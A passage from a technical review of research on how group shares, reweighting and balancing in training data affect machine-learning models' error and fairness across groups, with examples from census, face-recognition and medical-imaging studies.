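For 20 people with equal weights, the sum would be 0.05, so the reweighted set of 500 is about as noisy as a sample of 20. With 250 people from each group and no reweighting, the sum would be 0.002.

Rolf and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed model, they find the combination of weights and shares that gives the most precise estimate of a chosen weighted average of the groups' errors. If errors vary equally within each group, the best weights are all the same, and only the shares need adjusting. If errors vary more in one group, that group should get more examples and a smaller weight on each. The best shares then follow Neyman's rule, because the goal is again to estimate a single number.

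When collecting more data is impossible, it may be better to reweight only part of the way. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, derive an upper limit on a model's error that has two parts. One grows as the weights move away from the population the model will serve, and the other grows with the sum of the squared weights. The total weight on the minority that minimises this limit is

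(1 − s) × (share of the target population) + s × (share of the training data)

where s is between 0 and 1. It is closer to 1, meaning less reweighting, when the minority has few examples or the groups are similar. In practice they choose s by trying several values and checking the results on examples kept out of training.

They tested this on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. Women made up 1% of the 500 training examples but half of the test set. Over 20 runs, average accuracy was 82.1% without reweighting, 81.3% with full reweighting and 82.3% with partial reweighting. Accuracy also varied far more from run to run with full reweighting, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 0.6 and 0.5. The gain from partial reweighting over none is too small to matter here. It was also small when women were 10% of the training data, with accuracy rising from 82.8% to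 83.1%. The gain was larger in a test predicting reoffending, where accuracy rose from 65.2% to 66.8%.

Asiaee and Aryan are mainly concerned with how researchers measure the accuracy lost to fairness constraints, which are rules a model must satisfy during training. They use demographic parity, which requires the model to predict "yes" equally often in each group. If the training data has too few people from one group, a constraint may happen to shift the model towards that group and so seem to improve accuracy. They therefore recommend correcting the group proportions first and comparing the constrained model with the corrected one. In that comparison on the census data, the constraint lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 78.5%.

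The advice is sensible, but the paper's evidence that the problem occurs in practice is weak. In one experiment with 1,000 examples, 5% of them women, the constraint seemed to raise accuracy from the uncorrected model's 74.8% to 76.2%, but a corrected model scored 77.5%. Yet in a harder test with the same number of examples and only 1% women, the uncorrected model scored 82.3%. It is hard to see why that model would do so much worse with more women in the data. In the main test, with 30% women, the constraint lowered accuracy by about four points even compared with the uncorrected model.

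### Which errors more data can reduce

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide each group's error into three parts. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each on a different random sample, and taking the majority answer for each person.

- **Variance** is the error from individual models disagreeing with the majority answer. It is high when a flexible model learns from too few examples, and more data reduces it.
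- **Bias** is the error from the majority answer differing from the best possible one. This is a statistical term and has nothing to do with prejudice. It arises when a model is too simple, for instance when it fits a straight line to a curved relationship, and the remedy is a better model.
- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the information available. Two people with identical records may have different outcomes, and only new kinds of information can tell them apart.

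The gap between two groups is then the size of a sum of differences:

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

In Rolf and colleagues' formula, the terms that shrink with more data correspond roughly to variance, while δ_g combines noise with any remaining bias. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without new information or extra bias or variance. More data can widen a gap, because differences in noise and variance can cancel each other out. If one group has three points more noise and the other has three points more variance, their errors start out equal. As more data brings the variance to zero, a three-point gap appears.

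In Chen and colleagues' test on census income data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model missed by 40%. With the full training set, the model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, a gap of six percentage points. They projected that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about four points. The gap in false positives (low earners labelled as high earners) was 7.8 points with the full training set, and they projected about eight points with unlimited data. These projections are uncertain because they extend a curve well beyond the data, but they suggest that more of the same data would hardly change the false-positive gap.

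Recording more variables might do more. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men, a much smaller difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, in which case more detailed job categories could help. In a different test, which involved predicting book review ratings, they found that adding reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

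A group's size is also a poor guide to its error. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 70.8%.

Developers can estimate variance by retraining a model on different samples of their data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias are much harder to estimate, because both depend on the best possible rule, which is usually unknown. In practice, developers can train on increasing amounts of data and see whether each group's error is still falling.

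### Sampling from the worst-served group

Instead of fixing the shares in advance, a developer can adjust them during training. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, aim to make the highest group error as low as possible. Their basic algorithm works like this:

1. Start with any model, and set aside a comparison set with examples from every group.
2. Measure the model's error for each group on the comparison set.
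3. Draw a new example from the group with the highest error.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its error on that example.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then average the models from all the steps.

They prove that the highest group error approaches the lowest achievable level. The part of the gap due to stopping early shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Another part depends on the comparison set and is largest when some group has few examples there. The set therefore needs a reasonable number of examples from a rare group for the algorithm to measure the model's error on that group. The proof covers only convex problems, such as linear and logistic regression, where training cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the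 guarantee does not apply, although the method did lower the worst group's error for a small neural network that predicted hospital readmissions.

*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) found that always sampling from the group with the highest measured error can fail, because early measurements rest on few examples and an unlucky start can make an easy group look hard. In simulations, this rule often sampled groups in the wrong proportions. The paper's algorithm adds a margin to each group's measured error, with larger margins for groups with fewer examples, and samples from the group with the highest total. It also takes a minimum number of examples from every group. On a set of face photographs labelled by sex, the adaptive methods had higher worst-group accuracy than either equal shares or the dataset's natural shares. Accuracy was lowest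 for Asian faces, which made up 14% of the dataset.

Adaptive sampling wastes samples when the worst-served group has a high δ_g. In the census income data, the group with the lowest accuracy was white men, who were already 63% of the examples. Their accuracy levelled off at about 80.5%, but the algorithms kept sampling more of them, even though other groups could still have improved. To fix this, Shekhar and colleagues track whether each group's accuracy is still rising and favour the groups where it is. In a simulation built to have this problem, their method raised accuracy for the other group by four points and left the worst group's accuracy about the same. Abernethy and colleagues suggest the simpler fix of drawing some of the examples at random from the whole population.

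### Where the assumptions can fail

All these methods require knowing which group each example belongs to, and they assume that the labels are correct. Abernethy and colleagues warn that their method would reproduce the bias in arrest records if police stop one racial group more often.

New examples must also resemble the people the model will serve. Rolf and colleagues trained a model on 16,965 images of skin lesions, of which 7,401 came from a single study whose lesions were all benign. Leaving that study out improved the model's score on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. Their formula cannot represent this result because it never predicts that extra data will increase the error.

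The formula for the best shares assumes that extra data helps every group at the same rate. If the exponent p differs between groups, the best shares depend on the size of the dataset. For example, if a 10% minority has p = 0.5, the majority has p = 1, and both have the same σ², the minority's best share is about 53% of a dataset of 1,000 examples but 80% of one with 100,000. Shares that a developer works out from a small pilot sample could therefore be badly wrong for the full dataset.

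## Experiments that change group shares in a fixed-size training set

Researchers can test these predictions by training the same kind of model many times, on training sets of equal size, and changing only the group shares. From a labelled collection with plenty of examples from each group, they draw perhaps 10,000 examples with none from one group, then 10,000 with 10% from that group, and so on up to 100%. They test every model on the same held-out examples, one group at a time. Keeping the total constant ensures that no model improves merely because it had more data. But a training set made up entirely of one group can't be larger than that group, and all the sets must be the same size, so researchers often have to leave out much of the collection.

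### Five datasets with two groups each

Rolf and colleagues ran this experiment on five datasets, with ten trials for each.

| What the model predicts | Groups | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the thing in a picture moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 |
| Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 or over, younger patients | 4,092 |
| The rating in a book review | History, fantasy | 50,000 |
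| Whether an online student earns a certificate | Students with and without education beyond secondary school | 3,897 |
| Whether an adult earns over $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 |

Average error changed little across the middle range of group shares but rose when a group was nearly absent, by an amount that depended on the task. For skin lesions, error rose when less than about 20% of the images came from patients aged 55 or over. For animals and vehicles, it rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Error varied less with group shares in the other three datasets, but the best mix still included some examples from each group.

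The errors of the separate groups varied much more than the average did, as the formula for group error predicts.

Rolf and colleagues also used these runs, and others with different totals, to estimate the constants in the formula. In the animal and vehicle task, the exponents were about 0.5, and nearly all of the reducible error depended on the group's own examples. For older patients' skin lesions the exponent was only 0.2, so halving the error would take about 32 times as many examples, compared with four times at 0.5. Images of younger patients barely helped the model with older ones, although images of older patients did help with younger ones. For book ratings, certificates and income, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from each group. None of the ten exponents was above 0.54, so extra examples from a group probably help less in practice than in calculations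 with p = 1.

The same runs also tested reweighting. It helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training set, but even then it helped less than starting with good group shares. It made little difference for certificates and income, and it increased the error for book ratings.

### Recommending shares from a pilot sample

A developer planning a new collection can't run all these trials first, but might estimate the formula from a small sample. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with the book reviews. They estimated the constants from 2,500 reviews of each genre and calculated the shares that should minimize the higher of the two group errors. They then drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews with those shares. Averaged over ten trials, the higher group error was lower than with either population proportions or equal shares, and the average error was no higher.

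The recommended shares varied widely depending on which reviews were in the pilot sample. For a training set of 5,000 reviews, one genre's recommended share ranged from 0.0002 to 0.04. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.00002 to 0.82. The lowest figure in each case is about one review, and the formula is least reliable when a group has almost no examples. A developer would have only one pilot sample and could not tell whether it was misleading. Rolf and colleagues advise treating the result as one signal among many, especially if the new dataset will be much larger than the pilot.

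Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, had similar trouble fitting the formula to chest X-rays. Small changes in the data greatly changed the estimates, probably because some groups did no better with a larger share and so had no curve to fit. They used straight lines instead.

### Eighty-nine racial mixes of faces

Face recognition has had an unusually direct test of equal group shares. The training set BUPT-Balancedface has about 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 people, divided equally among four categories (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). Its companion test set, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each category. Some pairs show the same person and others show two different people.

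Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, drew 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface. Each had 5,000 people with 18 photographs apiece, and only the racial mix differed. One mix was equal, and the others ranged from nearly equal to a single category. The table gives the percentage accuracy on RFW of models trained on some of these sets. The last column is the variance, the average squared distance of the four accuracies from their mean.

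| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, rest equal | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| 60% African, rest equal | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 9.5 |
| 60% Caucasian, rest equal | 70.8 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 75.6 | 75.2 | 20.4 |
| Half African, half Caucasian | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 15.2 |
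| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise the mix with 30% African faces, which had the same average accuracy as the equal mix and a lower variance. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because about two-thirds of the reduction in variance came from a 1.4-point fall in accuracy on Caucasian faces. The variance also differs widely between almost identical mixes. Replacing about 80 of the African people with Indian people raised it from 8.2 to 12.2. Of the 22 mixes closest to equal, 21 had a lower variance than the equal mix, including the one with extra Caucasian faces, which the model already matched best. It seems more likely that the equal mix's variance was high by chance than that almost any departure from equality is fairer. Gwilliam and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures.

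The larger shifts in group shares are better evidence against equal shares. Training on 60% African faces gave accuracy at least as high as the equal mix for all four groups, and four points higher for African faces. Training on half African and half Caucasian faces gave higher accuracy than the equal mix for every group, even though the training set contained no Asian or Indian people.

Another of their experiments, repeated five times, supports this. They trained models on 7,000 people from a single category. A model trained only on Caucasian faces was right on 76.4% of the Asian pairs, while a model trained only on Asian faces was right on 71.8%. Three other training methods gave the same ordering. The Asian photographs in BUPT-Balancedface therefore seem less useful for training than the Caucasian ones, even for recognising Asian faces. This may be because faces fill more of the frame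 in the Asian and Indian training photographs than in the test photographs.

Variance in accuracy between groups is a poor measure of success here, because choosing a training set by variance alone would have meant levelling down. Training on the mix with the lowest variance, 25% African and 75% Asian, gave lower accuracy for every group than training on the equal mix, and nearly nine points lower for Caucasian faces.

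The models were also weak, averaging about 75% on a task where random guessing would score 50%, because each was trained on only 90,000 photographs. Models trained on all of BUPT-Balancedface average around 95% on RFW, and the best mix for a model short of data may not be the best for a stronger one. The race categories are crude too. Each photograph is labelled with one of four categories, sometimes not the one the person identifies with, so an "equal" mix is equal only according to those labels.

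Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways of adding 12,500 photographs to one category. One added five photographs of each of 2,500 people already in the set, and the other added ten photographs of each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of people already in the set raised accuracy more in all but one comparison. A quota based only on the number of people would not account for this. The result might not hold in a set that already has many photographs of each person.

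### Balanced and unbalanced face sets in 2026

Newer models trained on large, unbalanced collections do better on RFW than models trained on BUPT-Balancedface. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) lists nine models trained on the balanced set, with average accuracies of 94.7% to 96.8%, and four trained on bigger, unbalanced sets, with averages of 97.6% to 98.9%. The most accurate of the four was trained on WebFace12M, which has about 12 million photographs. Its error rate for its least accurate group was 1.45%, compared with 4.25% or more for the nine models trained on the balanced set. Its accuracy also varied less across the four groups, with a standard deviation of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.49 or more for those nine models.

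The larger set is clearly the better choice for users from any of the four groups. This doesn't show that imbalance is harmless, because the larger set is about nine times the size of the other and the training methods also differ. The spread in percentage points has to shrink as every group's accuracy approaches 100%, but the relative gap grew. The WebFace12M model's highest group error was 2.5 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for the balanced model.

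Another weakness of the usual RFW accuracy figure is that it allows a separate matching threshold for each group, chosen to suit that group, whereas a deployed system normally has one threshold for everybody (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026, *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*). When Linghu and colleagues replaced a 50-layer network with a 100-layer one, the spread in accuracy between groups fell from 0.93 to 0.67 points, but false matches under a single threshold became more unequal. They strongly discourage further use of the accuracy measure.

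They also trained the same 50-layer network on BUPT-Balancedface and on BUPT-GlobalFace, a larger set whose racial mix is close to the world population's. They tested both versions on RFW and another balanced test set, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW). The inequality scores in the table run from 0, where every group has the same error rate, to 1, where all the errors fall on one group.

| Test set and measure | Balanced training set | Larger, unbalanced training set |
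|---|---|---|
| RFW: genuine pairs accepted | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| RFW: inequality of false matches | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| RFW: inequality of missed matches | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| BFW: genuine pairs accepted | 76.6% | 74.9% |
| BFW: inequality of false matches | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| BFW: inequality of missed matches | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The unbalanced set led to more equal rates of missed matches on both tests, but to much less equal rates of false matches on BFW. The false-match scores are probably noisy. On the balanced training set, just switching to the 100-layer network raised the BFW score from 0.44 to 0.64. Balance may still help equalize false-match rates, an effect that RFW alone would not have revealed.

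Some developers now build balanced training sets from synthetic data. *SynthFaces* (2026) compares a model trained on a balanced set of synthetic faces with one trained on Vec2Face, another synthetic set. The ratio between racial groups' rates of missed matches, where 1 means parity, averaged 1.10 across five standard tests for the balanced set and 1.53 for Vec2Face. However, the model trained on the balanced set was less accurate overall, so some of the improvement in the ratio may come from worse performance on the better-served groups. The two sets also differ in ways other than their racial mix, which may explain part of the gap.

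### Women's and men's scans

The best-known experiment on group shares in medical imaging concerns sex. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each training set had 48,568 images, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% from women. The researchers kept the number of cases of each disease the same for both sexes and repeated the experiment with 20 different random samples. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it.

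Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. This also happened with CheXpert, a second collection of X-rays, and with three kinds of neural network. When a sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than when it supplied 50%, but raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant further gain. A balanced set was therefore about as good for each sex as a set containing only that sex, which is a strong argument for balance in this task.

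Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) re-examined the question in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* because they suspected problems in the data. Some patients in the NIH collection had a single X-ray and others had as many as 184, so a few people could dominate the training. The software that extracted disease labels from doctors' reports could also mistake "no change from previous" for a healthy result. Weng and colleagues therefore used one image per patient, preferring images with a recorded disease, and trained models with 0%, 50% or 100% women.

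The share of women in the training data still affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain all the gaps between the sexes. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH images, models were better on men even when every training image came from a woman. The reverse was true in CheXpert. Alloula and colleagues cite this work for cases in which more images of women brought no improvement. It does include such cases, but its general conclusion is that representation matters but is not sufficient.

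One suggested cause was that breast tissue obscures part of the lungs, which *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes as a difficulty for human radiologists too. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, and the gaps remained. They also took pneumothorax models trained on one collection and tested them on images from the other. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on, so something about those images or their labels must contribute to the gap. Changing the training shares would not remove that contribution. Treatment may play a part, since *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain, the tube that treats it.

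In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained models to outline organs in abdominal CT scans, using either only men's scans or an equal number of women's. In one of their two datasets, the outlines of men's kidneys were about 6% less accurate when the model had learned from women than from men. In the other, surprisingly, the outlines of women's left kidneys were 1.25% more accurate when the model had learned from men than from women. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second was small. Čevora and colleagues suggest that men's scans made better training data because men's organs varied more in size. They tested only all-male and all-female training sets, so their results don't show whether a mixed set would have been better for both sexes.

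Alloula and colleagues raised each group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, going from no women to all women, or from no men to all men, raised accuracy for that sex by only about 0.4 points. On photographs of skin lesions, the same change raised it by about 5.8 points. As a control, they also divided the examples into two groups at random. Raising a random group's share had no effect on accuracy for that group on X-rays and lowered it by about one point on skin lesions, so the 5.8 points are unlikely to be noise.

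The small X-ray effect contradicts Larrazabal and colleagues less than it might seem to, because Alloula and colleagues began with a model that had already learned from about 33,000 X-rays of both sexes. They varied the shares only in the fine-tuning, the further training that followed, so "no women" meant no additional women. The effect also depended on how much of the model they retrained. When they fine-tuned only the last layer of the skin-lesion model, the effect of sex shrank from 5.8 points to 0.4.

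AUC can also miss differences that matter to patients. It measures how well a model ranks images within a group, but a hospital has to choose a threshold score above which the model reports a disease. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no significant racial difference in AUC in any of them. At one shared threshold, however, 107 of the models had significantly different false positive rates between racial groups at one of the hospitals. The median difference was 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy images. The researchers then trained their own image-processing networks, some on the natural racial mix and some on a race-balanced subset, and found the same pattern with both, so balancing the data at that stage did not solve the problem. They suggest examining the threshold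 for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing it would work.

### Moving examples and collecting new ones

In a fixed-size experiment, every example added to one group replaces an example from another. Raising a minority's share of 10,000 examples from 5% to 25% adds 2,000 minority examples and removes 2,000 from the majority. A developer who collected 2,000 new minority examples would keep all 9,500 from the majority and have a training set of 12,000. The experiments therefore tend to exaggerate what the majority would lose if a developer collected more minority data. They better match the situation of a developer with a fixed budget who has to decide whose data to buy.

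The added examples also come from existing collections. Collecting new data brings in different people, but also different cameras, clinics and annotators, which can matter more than the demographic shares. In Alloula and colleagues' skin-lesion test, the source of the photographs had the largest effect, about 13 points, compared with six for sex and five for age. When Rolf and colleagues left out one source of skin images at a time, accuracy fell on images from the missing source.

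Data from a new clinic could therefore help a group more than any change in the mix of existing images, or less if the new images are poor or unlike those the model will be used on. This could matter for the Asian faces in BUPT-Balancedface. Increasing the share of the same photographs had little effect on accuracy for Asian faces, but that result doesn't show how much higher-quality photographs would have helped.

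## Experiments on why balance helps in some datasets and not in others

In the fixed-size experiments, giving a group a larger share of the training data sometimes raised that group's accuracy by several points and sometimes had no effect. A developer would like to know which to expect before collecting data. Alloula and colleagues looked for a rule by running their 11 mixes, from 0% to 100%, on 19 attributes in three real datasets. These were the chest X-rays and skin-lesion photographs already described, and Civil Comments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. They divided the comments by whether they mention topics such as race or religion.

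They fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy as its share of the training data rose. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on cases where the correct answer is "yes" and on cases where it is "no". Along the fitted lines, raising a group's share from 0 to 100% changed its balanced accuracy by between 0 and 14 points. The table gives some of these changes, averaged over the two groups.

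| Dataset | Groups | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Side view, frontal view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable scanner, fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Patients under 60, patients over 60 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | White patients, other patients | −0.3 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation, does not | 9.4 |
| Comments | Mentions race, does not | 3.7 |
| Comments | Mentions gender, does not | 2.3 |
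| Comments | Two random halves | 0.8 |

For the X-rays, the attributes that mattered most describe how a technician took the picture. Results from the random halves of the comment dataset suggest that a change of about one point there could be noise.

Developers usually expect a group to benefit from a larger share of the training data if it was rare in the original data, if the model performs badly on it, or if its outcomes are lopsided (nearly all "no", for example). Alloula and colleagues compared each of these three factors with how much the group gained, and none predicted the gains in all three datasets. For the skin lesions, all three correlations were close to zero. X-rays showing a support device, such as a tube, made up less than a fifth of the original training images, yet increasing their share did not improve the model's performance on them.

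The usual explanations fit the other two datasets better than this summary implies. In the comments dataset, a group's starting accuracy and its lopsidedness both tracked its gain, with absolute correlations of 0.93 and 0.95. Starting accuracy also correlated significantly with the gain on the X-rays (0.52). Groups with lower starting accuracy therefore tended to gain more in two of the three datasets, although each comparison covers only 10 to 22 groups.

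### How a model represents two groups

Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. The early layers of a neural network turn each input into a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the X-ray model), and the last layer combines those numbers into a "yes" or a "no". The list works like a position on a map, and the last layer draws a boundary across the map. If ill men and ill women are in one area and healthy men and women are in another, a boundary learned from men's images will also be right for women. If ill women are somewhere else, the boundary may be wrong there, and the model needs women's images to correct it. Each group's share of the training data should therefore matter only when the model gives the two groups different positions for the same correct answer.

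To measure this, they use total variation distance, which runs from 0 (the groups are identical) to 1 (they do not overlap). For each number in the list, they sort the values into 50 bins and compare the groups:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(b) − q(b)|

Here p(b) and q(b) are the proportions of the first and second group that fall in bin b. If three bins hold 50%, 30% and 20% of one group and 20%, 30% and 50% of the other, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. They calculate this separately for "yes" and "no" examples and average the results over the whole list.

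A simple test of the idea used handwritten digits. A small network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and half the digits were red and half green. Colour is irrelevant to this task, but the network has to distinguish between digits, so it should represent low and high digits differently. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green ones. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share of the training data fell, while the share of red digits had little effect. The usual explanations could not have predicted this difference, because the groups all had the same size, outcomes and starting accuracy.

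Alloula and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers part of the hypothesis. Take a pretrained model, freeze everything except its last layer, and train that layer twice, on two datasets that differ only in the shares of two groups. Suppose the distance between the groups is at most ε, for "yes" examples and for "no" examples. Then, ignoring plus and minus signs, for either group

difference in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

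If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy differs by half a point, changing the shares cannot move either group's accuracy by more than 6.5 points.

This is only an upper limit. Shares cannot matter much when the groups overlap, but they may or may not matter when the groups don't. The limit also doesn't cover training that changes the earlier layers, because the positions on the map then move. An extension covers more than two groups. In practice the limit can be very loose. For the skin lesions it was above 50 points for every attribute, while the largest average change from training only the last layer was about two points. The theorem also requires the distance between whole lists of numbers, but the researchers measured the average distance for one number at a time, which can be much smaller.

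The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore mostly experimental. In all three real datasets, group share had a larger effect for attributes with larger distances. When the researchers retrained the whole model or trained it from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33, which is weak, to 0.93, and each was calculated from a handful of attributes.

Alloula and colleagues also tried to reduce the separation directly, by penalising the X-ray model during its first round of training for placing groups apart. The distance between groups fell by 13%, and the average effect of group share fell from one point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a weaker model may have less to gain from better data. They call this evidence preliminary, which seems right.

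Their case study is closer to what a developer would do. It used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each already trained on more than a million images. The researchers predicted from the distances that balancing by X-ray view and type of procedure would matter most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. They then fine-tuned the models on 16,000 X-rays. Balancing by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three points, and balancing by sex or race had little effect. Across all the attributes, the correlation between distance and effect ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. The gain appears to be measured against a training set with no images from the group, so a developer who already has some would gain less.

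Separation in this sense differs from how easily a program can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained programs to guess a patient's sex from medical images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the programs scored 0.99 on the Boston chest X-rays and 0.72 on the skin lesions. Yet the share of women and men mattered much more for the skin lesions. A model can apparently register a patient's sex without mixing it up with the signs of disease. The difference may also have a simpler cause. Alloula and colleagues' skin model had started from only 2,000 images, compared with about 33,000 for the X-ray model, so it had more to learn from any new example.

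### Missing people and wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues found that removing a disadvantaged group from the training data barely changed the gap in true positive rates. This is the strongest evidence against collecting more data from such a group, but the detailed results support a narrower conclusion.

In the income data, the gap widened only when the training set had no women. Removing 80% of the women barely changed the gap, so the remaining 20% were evidently enough for the model to learn from. This agrees with the earlier experiments, where error rose mainly when a group was nearly absent. Removing all the women affected a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, even more, raising its gap from 0.10 to 0.30.

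Chest X-rays were a partial exception. The gap between men and women rose from 0.01 to 0.06 when the training set had no women, because the model detected 39% of women's conditions instead of 44%. The result also depends on the measure. With balanced accuracy, removing the disadvantaged group changed the gap by three to four points in both image datasets. The other five datasets were tables, where a model may learn about one group from another more easily.

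In some datasets the gap even shrank. When Ceccon and colleagues divided the income data by marital status and removed everyone unmarried, the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.29. About 45% of the married people earned over $50,000, compared with 7% of the unmarried. A model trained only on married people predicts a high income more often, which means it correctly identifies more of the unmarried high earners but probably also produces more false positives. So the smaller gap probably has little to do with fairness. In the credit and crime datasets, the gap varied so much between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 7 to 14 points) that the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

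The comparison with wrong labels also needs some care, because the errors were of the kind that most directly lowers a group's true positive rate. Ceccon and colleagues took members of the disadvantaged group whose correct answer was "yes" and randomly changed 20%, 80% or all of those answers to "no". The extreme versions are also implausible, since few real datasets would label every high-earning woman as a low earner. At 20%, the fairest comparison, wrong labels still did more damage than removing people, but by much less than the extreme cases suggest. Mislabelling a fifth of the positive cases raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.09 on the X-rays and from 0.09 to 0.16 on photographs of skin conditions, while removing a fifth of the group raised it to 0.04 and 0.11 respectively.

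Wrong labels widened the gap most where the data contained strong proxies, features that can stand in for a person's group. Ceccon and colleagues trained a model to predict the group from the other features. It scored above 0.93 on the income, crime and X-ray data, but below 0.70 on the reoffending and employment data, where the gap changed little.

A small gap between groups in such data can hide a lot of harm. In the reoffending data, a positive label means that a defendant did not reoffend. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled every Black defendant who had not reoffended as someone who had, the true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants. The model could not distinguish well between the two groups, so the wrong labels affected its predictions for both, and the gap narrowed slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

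Jones and Glocker found a similar pattern with proxies in an independent test on medical images. They relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, for 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. Accuracy fell significantly only on chest X-rays, where programs could guess the group with a score above 0.9. In the other datasets, the model had to treat both groups much alike, and the more numerous correct labels seem to have outweighed the wrong ones. Whether the harm is spread widely or concentrated therefore depends on how strong the proxies are and how many labels are wrong.

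Ceccon and colleagues conclude that when well-labelled examples from a disadvantaged group are scarce, developers should use them for testing first. They also warn against treating the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

### Why balancing can leave a shortcut in place

Balancing can also fail when the labels are correct, because the model has learned to use an attribute as a shortcut to the answer. In the photographs of celebrities, for example, far more women than men are blond, so a model may treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. Using equal numbers of women and men doesn't remove this link, since blond hair is still more common among the women. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, therefore study joint balancing, which gives each example the weight

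P(answer) × P(group) / P(answer and group together)

Suppose half the people are women, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men are blond. Then 25% of all people are blond, and 5% are blond men. Each blond man gets a weight of 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 2.5, and each blond woman 0.625. After weighting, 25% of each sex is blond, so sex alone no longer predicts hair colour.

A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, shows how a model can still go wrong after balancing. In one of Schrouff and colleagues' examples, a model classifies handwritten digits as small or large. Arrows lead to the image from three factors: the digit, the colour of a noisy strip along the top, and the position of a green cross on the left or right. Hidden common causes link each pair of factors, so large digits tend to appear with one strip colour and one cross position. Jointly balancing digit and colour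 removes the link between them, but the digit remains linked to the cross, so the model can use the cross instead of the digit. Because the cross is also linked to the colour, the model's errors can still differ by colour.

These models were tested on pictures without any of the links. When there was no cross, joint balancing raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0% and worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. With the cross, the balanced model reached only 64.7% overall and 55.5% in the worst group.

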